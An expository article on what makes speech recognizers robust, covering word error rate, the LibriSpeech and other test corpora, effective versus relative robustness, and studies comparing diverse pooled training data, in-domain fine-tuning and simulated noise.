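# Data diversity versus in-domain fine-tuning as the source of speech recognizer robustness

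## How speech recognition error and robustness are measured

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Nearly all current recognizers are neural networks that learn from recordings paired with transcripts. Researchers compare them by testing each one on a fixed set of recordings and counting the words it gets wrong. For English, those recordings have most often come from LibriSpeech, a public corpus of audiobooks. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes LibriSpeech as arguably the most widely used benchmark in academic research. A recognizer is robust if it stays accurate on speech unlike its training data, and a good LibriSpeech score is weak evidence of that.

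Speech recognizers caught up with human transcribers on LibriSpeech years ago. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reports an error rate of 5.33% for Baidu's recognizer on the easier of the two LibriSpeech test sets, against 5.83% for people, and by 2021 the best published figure had fallen to 1.4%. But in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a human on other datasets. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on LibriSpeech that got 2.7% of the words wrong on the easier test set, 27.6% on telephone conversations, and 29.9% on short texts that volunteers had recorded themselves reading.

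Radford and colleagues suspect that much of this gap comes from comparing two different abilities. A person who transcribes LibriSpeech has usually never studied the corpus, while the machine has trained on about 960 hours of it, so only the machine's score reflects performance on familiar material. Their recognizer, Whisper, was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with no tuning on the test corpora. On other corpora, it made 55.2% fewer errors than a LibriSpeech-trained model with the same LibriSpeech score. Finding which property of the training data causes such a difference requires a measure of error, a varied set of test corpora, and a definition of robustness that is separate from accuracy.

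### Word error rate

The standard measure is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the recognizer's output with a trusted reference transcript, finds the smallest number of single-word edits that turns one into the other, and divides by the length of the reference:

WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the recognizer substituted, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. In an invented example, the reference is "the nurse will call you back before noon on friday" and the recognizer returns "the nurse will call back before new moon on friday". It has dropped "you" (one deletion), turned "noon" into "moon" (one substitution) and added "new" (one insertion). Three errors in ten reference words give a WER of 30%. Because added words count as errors, WER can exceed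 100%, and Radford and colleagues report such values for several languages in which Whisper had little training data.

Differences between error rates are measured in percentage points. A fall from 20% to 15% is a reduction of 5 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 25%. The two are easy to confuse, and the relative figure usually sounds more impressive.

WER counts any mismatch with the reference as an error, even a difference in style. If the reference has "ten thousand dollars" and the recognizer writes "$10000", the score includes three errors (a substitution and two deletions) although the recognizer got every word right. Researchers therefore convert both texts to a common form before scoring. Radford and colleagues wrote a program for this that removes "um" and "uh", expands contractions, converts British spellings to American ones and turns number phrases into digits. On several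 datasets it cut WER by up to half, usually because of a quirk such as reference transcripts that put a space inside contractions. They developed the program by looking for cases where scoring had been unfair to Whisper, and they warn that it may therefore suit Whisper's transcription style better than those of other models.

Spelling conventions matter more when measuring robustness than in ordinary benchmarking. A model trained on a corpus learns its spelling conventions along with its sounds, so part of its apparent advantage over a model that has never seen the corpus comes from spelling. Error rates from different studies are often not comparable in the way that rates scored identically within one study are.

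### The test corpora

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of English speech sampled at 16 kHz, according to OpenSLR, the site that distributes it. The recordings come from LibriVox, a project whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. The training portion is about 960 hours, split into sets of roughly 100, 360 and 500 hours.

The corpus has two test sets, test-clean and test-other, whose names are a little misleading. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Librispeech*, ran a recognizer trained on read newspaper articles over all the audio and ranked the speakers by its error rate. They labelled the better-recognized half "clean" and the worse half "other". For test-clean they drew 20 men and 20 women at random from the clean half and used about eight minutes from each, some 5 hours and 20 minutes in all. For test-other they deliberately picked harder speakers, from the third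 quartile of the ranking. "Clean" therefore means easy for a 2015 newspaper recognizer, and they note that their selection favoured better recordings and accents closer to US English. No speaker appears in both training and test data, so a model tested on test-clean faces new voices, but they are reading the same sort of book under the same sort of conditions as the training speakers.

The table below lists the other corpora that recur in this literature. The last column gives the WER that Radford and colleagues measured on each corpus for a LibriSpeech-trained model from the open-source SpeechBrain toolkit.

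| Corpus | Kind of speech | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Audiobooks, easier speakers | 2.1 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | Audiobooks, harder speakers | 5.4 |
| WSJ | News articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud | 7.4 |
| TED-LIUM | TED conference talks | 11.9 |
| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament (English part) | 17.8 |
| Common Voice | Short texts read by volunteers, whose recordings vary widely in quality | 30.6 |
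| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 33.0 |
| CallHome | Telephone conversations, mostly between family and friends | 38.9 |
| AMI, headset | Meetings, each speaker wearing a microphone | 44.5 |
| CORAAL | Interviews with speakers of African American Language | 44.9 |
| AMI, distant | The same meetings through one microphone in the room | 75.4 |
| CHiME-6 | Conversation in people's homes, distant microphones | 79.5 |

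The test sets are difficult for several different reasons. The two AMI rows have the same speakers and the same words, so the 30.9-point difference between them comes almost entirely from microphone placement. Switchboard audio is sampled at 8 kHz, half the rate of LibriSpeech, so the signal contains nothing above 4 kHz. Common Voice is read speech, like LibriSpeech, but its error rate is nearly fifteen times that of test-clean, so the difference between read and conversational speech can't be the whole explanation. WSJ is the most similar to LibriSpeech because it is also read speech recorded in good conditions.

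Zero errors is not a realistic target on every test set, because people also make more errors on harder material and the reference transcripts contain mistakes. *Deep Speech 2* reports human error rates on accented English from VoxForge, a collection of volunteers' recordings. These range from 4.85% for American and Canadian speakers to 22.15% for Indian speakers, where the machine scored 22.44%. A high error rate on speech outside LibriSpeech is therefore only partly a sign that the recognizer is brittle.

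### Domains, training and decoding

A domain is a set of recordings, such as audiobooks or phone calls, that share a source, speaking style and recording conditions. Test data is in-domain for a model if it comes from a domain the model was trained on, and out-of-domain otherwise. Researchers call the change from one to the other distribution shift.

A test on a dataset is zero-shot if the model has used none of that dataset's training data. The test speech can still resemble speech the model was trained on. For example, a recognizer trained on thousands of hours of online lectures, but not on TED-LIUM, would be zero-shot on TED-LIUM, which consists of similar talks.

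Training often has two stages. Pre-training is the first and larger stage, and may use transcribed audio or only raw audio. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually from one domain. Training is weakly supervised when the transcripts come from the web along with the audio and nobody has checked them. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper this way.

The last step, decoding, converts the network's output into words. For each short slice of audio, a typical recognizer produces a probability for every letter or word fragment. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol each time. The alternative adds a language model, trained only on text, which scores how plausible a sequence of words is. The decoder keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the one with the best combined score from the recognizer and the language model, so a language model could well have corrected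 "before new moon" to "before noon". The simplest language model is an n-gram model, built from counts of short word sequences. Larger neural language models usually work better.

The language model used in decoding can change the word error rate even when the training audio stays the same. Likhomanenko and colleagues' LibriSpeech-trained model had an error rate of 27.6% on Switchboard with greedy decoding and 20.0% with an n-gram model built from text in the test domain. On test-clean, the same change lowered the error rate only from 2.7% to 2.5%. A recognizer decoded with a language model from the test domain has had some in-domain help, even if all its training audio was out-of-domain, so a fair comparison has to hold decoding constant.

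### Effective and relative robustness

Speech researchers take their definitions of robustness from image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers, most of them trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, in 213 test conditions. They started from the premise that accuracy on a shifted test set alone is a poor measure of robustness. Suppose model A gets 80% right on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B gets 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on both tests, but model A is more robust because its accuracy drops by only 5 points, compared with 14 for model B.

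Plotting standard accuracy against shifted accuracy for many ordinary classifiers, they found that the points lay close to a line, so standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy quite well. Effective robustness is the distance above that line. For a model f with accuracy acc₁ on the standard test and acc₂ on the shifted one,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. An ordinary model has ρ near zero.

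They fitted β only to the 78 "standard" models, those trained on the usual ImageNet data with no attempt at robustness. Including the robust models would have pulled the line towards the models it was used to evaluate. They fitted the line to logit-transformed accuracies because this gave the best fit. Each accuracy p becomes logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the line is logit(acc₂) ≈ a · logit(acc₁) + b, and the prediction is then converted back to an ordinary accuracy. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the remaining errors, is about 0.70 wide, while the step from 50% to 51% is only 0.04. On ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set, the line accounted for almost all the variation between models (r² = 1.00). The fit was looser on one set of video frames (r² = 0.83).

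Relative robustness is simpler. If someone modifies a model f, by changing its training data for instance, and obtains f′, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

which is just the improvement on the shifted test.

For word error rates, where lower is better, both subtractions turn round so that positive values are still good:

ρ(f) = β(WER₁(f)) − WER₂(f)

τ(f′) = WER₂(f) − WER₂(f′)

WER₁ is now the error rate on the reference test set, usually LibriSpeech test-clean, and WER₂ the error rate elsewhere.

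In an invented example, two ordinary recognizers trained on LibriSpeech have error rates of 5% and 3% on the reference set and 40% and 32% on a collection of phone calls. A straight line through these results rises four percentage points on phone calls for each point on the reference set. A third recognizer has 2.7% error on the reference set, so the line predicts 32 − 0.3 × 4 = 30.8% on phone calls. Its actual error there is 12%, so its effective robustness is 30.8 − 12 = 18.8 percentage points.

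On the logit scale, with accuracy taken as 100% minus WER, the prediction is 30.5% and the effective robustness 18.5 points, so the choice hardly matters here. It matters a good deal further from the baselines. For a recognizer at 1% on the reference set, the straight line predicts 24.0% on phone calls and the logit line 18.4%. The straight line also implies that a flawless score on audiobooks would go with 20% errors on the phone, whereas on the logit line the predicted error on the phone shrinks to zero as the error on audiobooks does. (The logit scale has its own trouble with speech, since a WER above 100% has no logit at all.)

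A recognizer can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than others. Suppose a fourth invented model has an error rate of 8% on the reference set and 42% on phone calls. The straight line predicts 52% on phone calls, so the model has 10 points of effective robustness, but it is worse than both baselines on both tests. If its makers had built it by modifying the 5% baseline, its relative robustness would be 40 − 42 = −2 points.

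Some of the classifiers that Taori and colleagues studied had undergone adversarial training, which exposes a model to images altered slightly to fool it. Among variants of one standard network, ResNet-50, the adversarially trained ones averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness on a test built from near-identical video frames. They were more robust than expected for their accuracy, but their accuracy was low. Taori and colleagues concluded that an intervention is useful only if both numbers are positive.

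Speech researchers have adopted the method with few changes. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025), which trains Whisper-style recognizers on openly documented web data, used 11 LibriSpeech-trained models as the ordinary models, test-clean as the reference, and the average WER over five sets from AMI, Common Voice, CHiME-6 and CORAAL as the out-of-domain score. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) uses the term "reference" instead of the earlier "in-distribution" because a zero-shot model was never trained on that distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) found that the choice of reference can change the results drastically.

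### Hours, breadth and resemblance

If a recognizer trained on web audio makes far fewer errors on phone calls than the trend line for LibriSpeech models predicts, its training data probably differed from theirs in at least three ways. It had more hours of audio and more breadth, meaning a greater variety of speakers, accents, styles, topics and recording conditions, and it may have included recordings much like the test set. Most experiments change all of these together, so any of them could explain the lower error.

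More training audio can outweigh a closer match to the test data. Panayotov and colleagues reported that models trained on LibriSpeech, which has about twelve times as much audio as WSJ, made fewer errors on the WSJ test sets than models trained on WSJ itself. Likhomanenko and colleagues found the same with a later neural architecture and greedy decoding. On a WSJ test set, their LibriSpeech model had an error rate of 7.9%, compared with 11.7% for their WSJ model. Both corpora consist of carefully read text, however, so the LibriSpeech model was tested on speech fairly similar to its training data. Likhomanenko and colleagues say that a dataset's size and its "in-domainness" are difficult to separate, and give these two corpora as the example.

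More data of the same kind may improve accuracy without improving robustness. Taori and colleagues tested this on images by cutting the ImageNet training set by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Models trained on less data were less accurate but stayed on the line described above. Reducing the number of image categories had the same result. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the smaller sets were random samples from one source, and that size might start to help robustness only once a model is close to its ceiling on the original test, beyond the sizes they tried.

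In the tests by Taori and colleagues, several classifiers trained on a billion Instagram images had positive effective robustness on ImageNetV2, about 1.5 points. A classifier trained on 300 million images collected by Google, roughly 300 times the standard amount, had −0.23. They suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels could explain the difference, but they did not vary either one while holding dataset size fixed. Their abstract credits "larger and more diverse datasets" with the gains, but the experiments do not separate the effect of size from that of diversity.

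Resemblance between training and test data is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it depends on the choice of test as well as the training data. Taori and colleagues faced this problem with ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The best models trained on extra data had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on it, which would be remarkable if they had learned only from photographs. But nobody outside the companies concerned knew how many drawings and paintings were in the Instagram training images, so Taori and colleagues wrote to the researchers who had used them to ask. The same problem arises in speech because web audio includes talks, interviews and podcasts. Radford and colleagues thought the risk of overlap with TED-LIUM high enough to search their training transcripts for duplicates of it, but removing duplicates still leaves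 thousands of hours of other people's talks in the training data.

The effect of broad training data is also hard to separate from the effect of its resemblance to the test set, because a broad enough collection will contain something like almost any public one. If breadth makes a model less sensitive to accent, room and microphone in general, the benefit should extend to kinds of speech absent from the training data, whereas a benefit that comes from training on similar recordings will be limited to the kinds of speech in the collection. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by keeping the hours of audio equal, varying the number of sources, and excluding the test domain from the training data. It would also have to control transcript quality, which tends to vary with the audio source.

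## Google's 2018 recognizer trained on six kinds of speech

*Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training* (Narayanan, Misra and colleagues, 2018) describes an early large experiment by Google on varied training audio. The researchers pooled English speech from six Google applications, trained one recognizer on all of it, and tested it on telephone conversations, which they had kept out of the pool. They also trained recognizers on single domains and on the telephone speech itself, so the results compare broad and in-domain training on the same test. They did not train every recognizer on the same number of hours of audio, which limits what the results can show about the effect of varied training data.

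### The training data and the recognizer

The training data totaled 162,000 hours, which Google's researchers believed was more speech than anyone had used to train a single model. YouTube videos of many kinds made up 117,000 hours. Dictation contributed 18,000, voice search (spoken queries to Google) 16,000, and commands to Google Home speakers, recorded from across a room, 8,000. Call-center recordings and other kinds of search added about 1,000 hours each. People transcribed everything except the YouTube audio, which had semi-supervised (partly automatic) transcripts.

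During training, software altered each recording at random. For every model in the study, it reduced the sampling rate from 16 kHz to 8 kHz with a probability of one half. For some models it also added simulated background noise, and for some it simulated codecs, the programs that compress audio for storage or transmission and lose detail in the process. To simulate codecs, it compressed and decompressed each recording with one of six MP3 or AAC settings, or left it alone.

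The acoustic model, which turns sound into speech units, was a five-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that processes audio in order and retains information from earlier moments. Every 30 milliseconds it estimated which of 8,192 speech sounds was present. A 5-gram language model with a 4-million-word vocabulary then helped choose the transcript. Narayanan and colleagues used the same language model in every experiment, so the differences between their recognizers come from the acoustic training. The language model was trained on text from sources such as search queries and dictation, so it probably suited tests on those kinds of speech better than tests on phone conversations.

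### Single-domain models and the pooled model

The table gives the WER of three single-domain models and the pooled model, without simulated noise or codecs. "Telephony" is the held-out domain, which resembles call-center speech but is more conversational.

| Test set | Voice search and dictation model (about 34,000 hours) | Call-center model (1,000 hours) | YouTube model (117,000 hours) | Pooled model (162,000 hours) |
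|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search, 16 kHz | 10.5 | 98.6 | 16.3 | 10.2 |
| Dictation, 16 kHz | 7.7 | 97.8 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Dictation, 8 kHz | 8.2 | 24.1 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Call-center, 8 kHz | 25.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| YouTube, 16 kHz | 54.9 | 97.2 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Telephony, 8 kHz | 31.4 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 20.9 |

The call-center model got almost every word of voice search wrong, mostly because its training audio was sampled at 8 kHz and so contained nothing above 4 kHz. When Narayanan and colleagues downsampled the dictation test set to 8 kHz, the model's error on it fell from 97.8% to 24.1%. That is still about three times the error of the model trained on dictation. Speaking style, vocabulary, accent or the small training set could explain the remaining gap.

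Sampling rate can't explain the voice search and dictation model's 54.9% error on YouTube, because both kinds of audio were at 16 kHz. The YouTube model lost much less accuracy when tested on voice search, where it had 16.3% error. It also matched the call-center model on call-center speech and had the lowest error of the three single-domain models on telephony.

The pooled model equalled or beat each single-domain model on that model's own test sets, except on YouTube, where its error was 0.4 percentage points higher. The comparison with the voice search and dictation model is the most useful for judging robustness, because the two are nearly tied on voice search, with errors of 10.2% for the pooled model and 10.5% for the other. If voice search is the reference test set, the two should do about equally well elsewhere, but on telephony the pooled model's error was 20.9%, 10.5 points lower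 than the other model's. The pooled model is therefore more robust as well as slightly more accurate.

### Why the YouTube result has several explanations

Narayanan and colleagues attribute the YouTube model's better generalization "most likely" to the varied sources in its training set. But that set also had more than three times as many hours as the voice search and dictation model's, and over a hundred times as many as the call-center model's. They did not train a model on a 34,000-hour sample of YouTube or on 117,000 hours of voice search. Either model would have helped separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety.

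Hours alone don't account for the order of the results on telephony. The call-center model, with 1,000 hours, made fewer errors there than the model with about 34,000 hours of voice search and dictation. Resemblance to the test speech is the obvious reason, and Narayanan and colleagues measured it. They took 50 recordings from each domain and summarized the sound of each one as a list of 32 numbers. For two domains i and j they then computed

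R = (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / M

where S is the average distance of a domain's recordings from their own centre and M is the distance between the two centres. A high R means that the two clouds of points overlap a good deal. The score against telephony was 5.22 for call-center speech, 4.81 for YouTube, 4.16 for dictation, 4.14 for the home-speaker commands and 3.30 for voice search. So the YouTube set had the most hours, almost certainly the most breadth, and the second-closest resemblance to the test speech. Fifty recordings is a small sample, but the ranking agrees with what one would expect.

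Cleaner transcripts probably don't explain why the model trained on YouTube generalized best, since YouTube was the only part of the pool that people had not transcribed by hand.

The pooled model's 3.3-point lead over the YouTube model on telephony has the same problem. Pooling added 45,000 hours and five more domains, including call-center speech, the closest match to the test. Those 1,000 hours of call-center speech may account for much of the lead. They seem to have helped on the call-center test set, since the YouTube model and the call-center model each had about 20% error there and the pooled model had 16.4%.

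Training data can also vary in less obvious ways, such as the length of the recordings. In *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models*, Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with a newer design in which one network produces the words directly. Trained only on voice search, the model had 58.0% error on call-center conversations, which were absent from its training data. Trained on a mixture of search, home-speaker, telephone and YouTube audio, it had 34.7%. Most of the search-only model's errors were deletions. It output nothing for long stretches because it had trained on clips of a few seconds and the test conversations lasted several minutes. The researchers then simulated long recordings during training by carrying the network's memory over from one clip to the next, which cut the broadly trained model's error to 25.4% without any new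 audio.

In the same study, longer training on voice search alone kept improving a model's voice search score but worsened its performance on other domains, so the decline did not show up in its voice search score. The model's error on YouTube rose from 34.5% after 50,000 training steps to over 60% by the end of training.

### What in-domain data added

Narayanan and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on about 700 hours of telephone speech. Its error on the telephony test was 13.5%, 7.4 points lower than the pooled model's, though that model had trained on more than 200 times as much audio. Pooling diverse speech had reduced error on telephone calls, which the pooled model hadn't seen in training, but by far less than training on telephone speech did.

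They then fine-tuned existing models on telephone speech, updating every layer at a low learning rate and stopping early to avoid overfitting. The table shows the word error rate (WER) on telephone speech.

| Telephone speech used in training | Starting from the pooled model | Starting from the voice search and dictation model | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 31.4 | |
| 10 hours | 13.2 | 16.3 | |
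| 30 hours | 12.2 | 14.6 | |
| 100 hours | 11.3 | 13.0 | |
| 700 hours | 10.1 | 10.9 | 13.5 |

When fine-tuned on 10 hours of telephone speech, the pooled model did slightly better than the model trained from scratch on 700 hours. The voice search and dictation model needed about 100 hours to do as well. Broad pre-training therefore greatly reduced the amount of in-domain data needed, which is the study's most practical result for anyone who has to pay transcribers.

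The broader starting point helped less as more telephone data was added. Its lead over the narrow one was 10.5 points with no telephone speech, 3.1 with 10 hours, 1.7 with 100 and 0.8 with 700. At 700 hours, even the narrow starting point beat training from scratch by 2.6 points, so most of the gain at that size came from a large amount of earlier training. The remaining 0.8 points could come from breadth or from the pooled model's additional 128,000 hours of data.

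The same ordering appears in recent work with different models. Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible ASR*, tested recognizers on customer-support calls in Indian-accented English. Without tuning, the error rate was 28.7% for OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, 29.5% for an English model from Nvidia, and 27.2% for Google's commercial telephone recognizer. Training a model from scratch on 50 hours of these calls gave an error rate of 24.1%, and fine-tuning the Nvidia model on the same 50 hours gave 15.2%.

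The model trained from scratch on the small in-domain set did much worse on customers, who call from anywhere, than on the company's agents, who mostly speak from quiet offices (30.9% error against 18.7%). Fine-tuning the Nvidia model instead reduced the error on customers to 17.8%. In Hindi, where Nvidia had pre-trained on 2,900 hours instead of 24,500, fine-tuning beat training from scratch by a smaller margin, 23.3% against 28.9%. Godambe and colleagues suggest that the margins differ because of the amount of pre-training data, though the two languages differ in other ways too.

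Narayanan and colleagues say that fine-tuning the pooled model to one domain raised its error on the others, but they give no figures (later studies do). In experiments they did not report in detail, adding the telephone speech to the pool and training on everything together preserved performance on the other domains. In *Domain Adaptation Using Factorized Hidden Layer for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, Sim, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) left most of the network unchanged and adapted a multi-domain model to two unseen domains by adding a compact set of domain-specific parameters. They found this more effective than fine-tuning selected parts of the network.

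### Simulated noise and codecs

Simulating thousands of rooms is cheaper than recording people in them. Narayanan and colleagues used a setup similar to one that other Google researchers had built for the Google Home speaker. *Generation of large-scale simulated utterances in virtual rooms to train deep-neural networks* (Kim, Misra and colleagues, 2017) describes how those researchers generated about 3 million virtual rooms, each with its own size, echo, microphone position and up to three sources of noise. The simulator treats walls as mirrors, so an echo behaves like sound from a copy of the person talking, standing behind the wall. If that copy is d metres from the microphone and its sound has bounced g times, the sound arrives after d/c seconds with a strength proportional to rᵍ/d, where c is the speed of sound and r measures how well the walls reflect. The simulator adds up the sound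 from thousands of such copies to get the sound of the room.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on voice queries played back and re-recorded on three devices in a real room. Models trained without simulation had 49% to 56% error on these recordings, while models trained with it had about 22%. On the original clean recordings, their error was nearly the same, at 12.02% and 11.97%.

The 2018 study found much the same for its narrower model, which handled voice search and dictation. Adding simulated noise to the training data cut the model's error on noisy dictation from 30.6% to 12.3% and raised its error on clean dictation only slightly, from 7.7% to 7.8%. Simulating codecs also helped, even on codecs absent from training. With Opus compression, for instance, the error on voice search fell from 10.8% to 10.2%.

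In the pooled model, both kinds of simulation hurt accuracy outside the conditions they imitated. Simulated noise cut the error on noisy dictation from 24.5% to 15.5%, but raised it from 7.6% to 8.4% on clean dictation and from 7.9% to 10.1% on dictation at 8 kHz. Codec simulation helped on heavily compressed MP3 and hurt nearly everywhere else. On telephony, the unseen domain, the model did best with neither, with an error of 20.9%, compared with 22.3% with noise and 22.8% with codecs.

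Narayanan and colleagues suspected that one cause was the imbalance of the training pool, in which clean and noisy versions of the smaller domains were a minor share. They thought another was that the network had too many kinds of variation to learn at once. Balancing the domains may not help, since the 2019 study found that telephone error was 11.9% when each domain was sampled equally and 8.7% when domains were sampled in proportion to size. In *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets*, Park and colleagues (2019) trained on the same Google data and mixed noisy recordings with recordings in which they had blanked out random stretches of time and bands of frequency. Their error rates fell in every test domain.

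The case for simulation is stronger for smaller training sets, and Likhomanenko and colleagues also found that added noise helped models transfer between corpora. In *SimClass* (2025), a study of classroom speech, training with many kinds of noise, including cars and traffic, worked better than training with background chatter alone.

Simulated variation may only partly replace real recordings. In *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2025) trained a small Whisper-type network on LibriSpeech alone, randomly varying the pitch, loudness and vowels of the recordings. On a set of schoolchildren's speech, these changes and longer training cut the error rate from 77.3% to 58.0%. OpenAI's Whisper model of the same design, trained on real web audio, had an error rate of 31.7%.

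In *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated variety by fine-tuning an Amharic recognizer with a larger collection of recordings that included several dialects, with simulated telephone distortion, or with both. The larger collection alone consistently worked better than the distortion alone, even though the test recordings had the same kinds of simulated distortion. Using both worked best, cutting the error on a simulated 2G phone line with dropouts from 79.4% to 60.7%, though the error rose from 23.2% to 25.8% on the read speech that the original recognizer handled best. Simulation may help less on real phone lines than these figures suggest. In *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), a study of software that locates word boundaries in recordings, training with simulated telephone codecs improved accuracy on codecs absent from the training data, but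 improved it less on real telephone lines.

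## One public corpus against all of them combined

Google's 2018 training pool was private, and YouTube audio made up nearly three quarters of it. Likhomanenko and colleagues at Facebook made a similar comparison with public corpora. They trained one network design separately on each of five corpora and then on all five together, and tested every model on every corpus. They also tested the models on home conversations from CHiME-6 and videos posted publicly on social media, two kinds of speech that none of the models had trained on.

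### Five corpora and one design

The corpora were WSJ (81.5 hours), TED-LIUM (452), Common Voice (693), LibriSpeech (960) and a set of phone calls from Switchboard and the larger Fisher corpus (2,300). Together they came to about 4,500 hours, half of it phone calls.

Every model was a 270-million-parameter Transformer, a network that can relate any moment of a recording to any other. The models output letters instead of the word fragments many recognizers use, because the sets of fragments built from the different corpora had less than half their entries in common. The researchers tuned settings separately for each training set, so each single-corpus model was well optimized for its own benchmark. They trained the combined model on every clip once per pass through the data, without rebalancing the corpora. This took 14 days on 16 graphics processors, compared with one to three days for the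 single-corpus models.

The table gives the WER on public test sets with greedy decoding.

| Training corpus | Hours | LibriSpeech test-clean | LibriSpeech test-other | TED-LIUM | Common Voice | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM | 452 | 12.4 | 22.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 23.6 |
| Common Voice | 693 | 36.3 | 39.1 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 46.9 |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 27.6 |
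| Phone calls | 2,300 | 14.4 | 28.6 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 6.9 |
| All five | 4,500 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 5.8 |

The WSJ model, which had the fewest hours, did worst on average, with 32.7% error on test-clean and 78.0% on Common Voice.

The combined model made fewer errors on every test set than the model trained on that set's own corpus. The gain was largest on WSJ, where the error fell from 11.7% to 2.0%, and smallest on test-clean, where it fell from 2.7% to 2.5%. On test-clean alone, the LibriSpeech model and the combined model would seem about equally good. But the combined model had trained on all five corpora, so none of these tests was out-of-domain for it.

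### Speech that none of the models had trained on

Facebook's video corpus covers a wide range of speakers, accents, topics and recording conditions. The researchers divided its test data into clean, noisy and extreme sets, with the extreme set being the hardest to hear. For comparison, they trained the same network on 5,000 hours of transcribed video of the same kind. The table again gives greedy WER, and the last column shows results on the CHiME-6 evaluation set.

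| Training data | Hours | Clean video | Noisy video | Extreme video | CHiME-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 81.5 | 66.3 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 95.8 |
| TED-LIUM | 452 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 44.1 | 70.5 |
| Common Voice | 693 | 65.4 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 79.6 |
| Phone calls | 2,300 | 28.8 | 33.8 | 44.7 | 67.0 |
| All five | 4,500 | 16.0 | 22.4 | 32.9 | 56.9 |
| All five, with added noise | 4,500 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 32.7 | 51.7 |
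| In-house video | 5,000 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 27.9 | |

The LibriSpeech model and the combined model differ by 0.2 percentage points in error on test-clean, but on video the combined model's error is lower by 12.5 points (clean), 15.2 (noisy) and 17.4 (extreme). With test-clean as the reference test set, nearly all of the difference on video counts as robustness.

The combined model was trained on 4,500 hours of audio and the video model on 5,000, so comparing them is a fairly good test of how much in-domain data helps. The video model was better by only 1.4 points on clean video, but by 5.0 on extreme video. Together, audiobooks, news, talks, phone calls and volunteers' recordings were therefore a good substitute for clean social media video, but a poorer one for the noisiest.

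The model trained on 452 hours of TED talks had lower error on all three video sets than the models trained on 960 hours of audiobooks (LibriSpeech) or 2,300 hours of phone calls, so hours of training data do not explain the order of the single-corpus models. The phone model was at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it only the frequencies that phone audio contains, up to 4 kHz, so it could not use the upper half of the sound in the videos. On extreme video, its error was also only 0.6 points higher than the TED model's. The LibriSpeech model did not have this disadvantage, since both its corpus and the TED corpus are at 16 kHz, and it had twice the hours.

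Breadth alone doesn't easily explain the Common Voice results. The corpus varies a great deal in speakers and sound quality, and it has about 1.5 times as many hours as TED-LIUM, yet the model trained on it got 65.4% of the words wrong on clean video. Its speakers all do the same narrow task, though, which is reading aloud short pieces of text from Wikipedia, about ten words at a time. A typical clip has under two words per second, compared with nearly three in TED-LIUM and about two and a half in the video test sets. The variety of voices and microphones evidently didn't prepare the model for people talking freely. Likhomanenko and colleagues conclude only that Common Voice may be very different from the other corpora, and they didn't test which difference mattered.

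On CHiME-6, the phone model did best of the five, ahead of the TED model, perhaps because only it was trained on conversation. A corpus that transfers well to one kind of speech may not transfer well to another, as one would expect if similarity to the test data explains part of the result.

These results don't show how much of the combined model's advantage came from its extra hours. It had 4.7 times as much audio as the LibriSpeech model, and there was no model trained on 4,500 hours of audiobooks alone to compare it with. The phone model offers a partial check, because it had 2.4 times as much audio as the LibriSpeech model, all of one kind. It did better on the other two sets but no better on clean video (28.8% against 28.5%), so extra hours alone are unlikely to explain the combined model's drop to 16.0%.

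### What noise and language models added

To make the version with added noise, the researchers trained the combined model further, mixing random sounds into 40% of the recordings and simulated or measured room echo into 20%. This lowered the WER on CHiME-6 by 5.2 points, to 51.7%, and on video by less than one point. The average WER on the public corpora rose slightly, from 6.6% to 6.8%. The CHiME-6 result was close to the 51.3% of the official baseline, which had trained on CHiME-6 itself and also used a language model, but well above the 38.6% of the best single acoustic model in that year's CHiME challenge.

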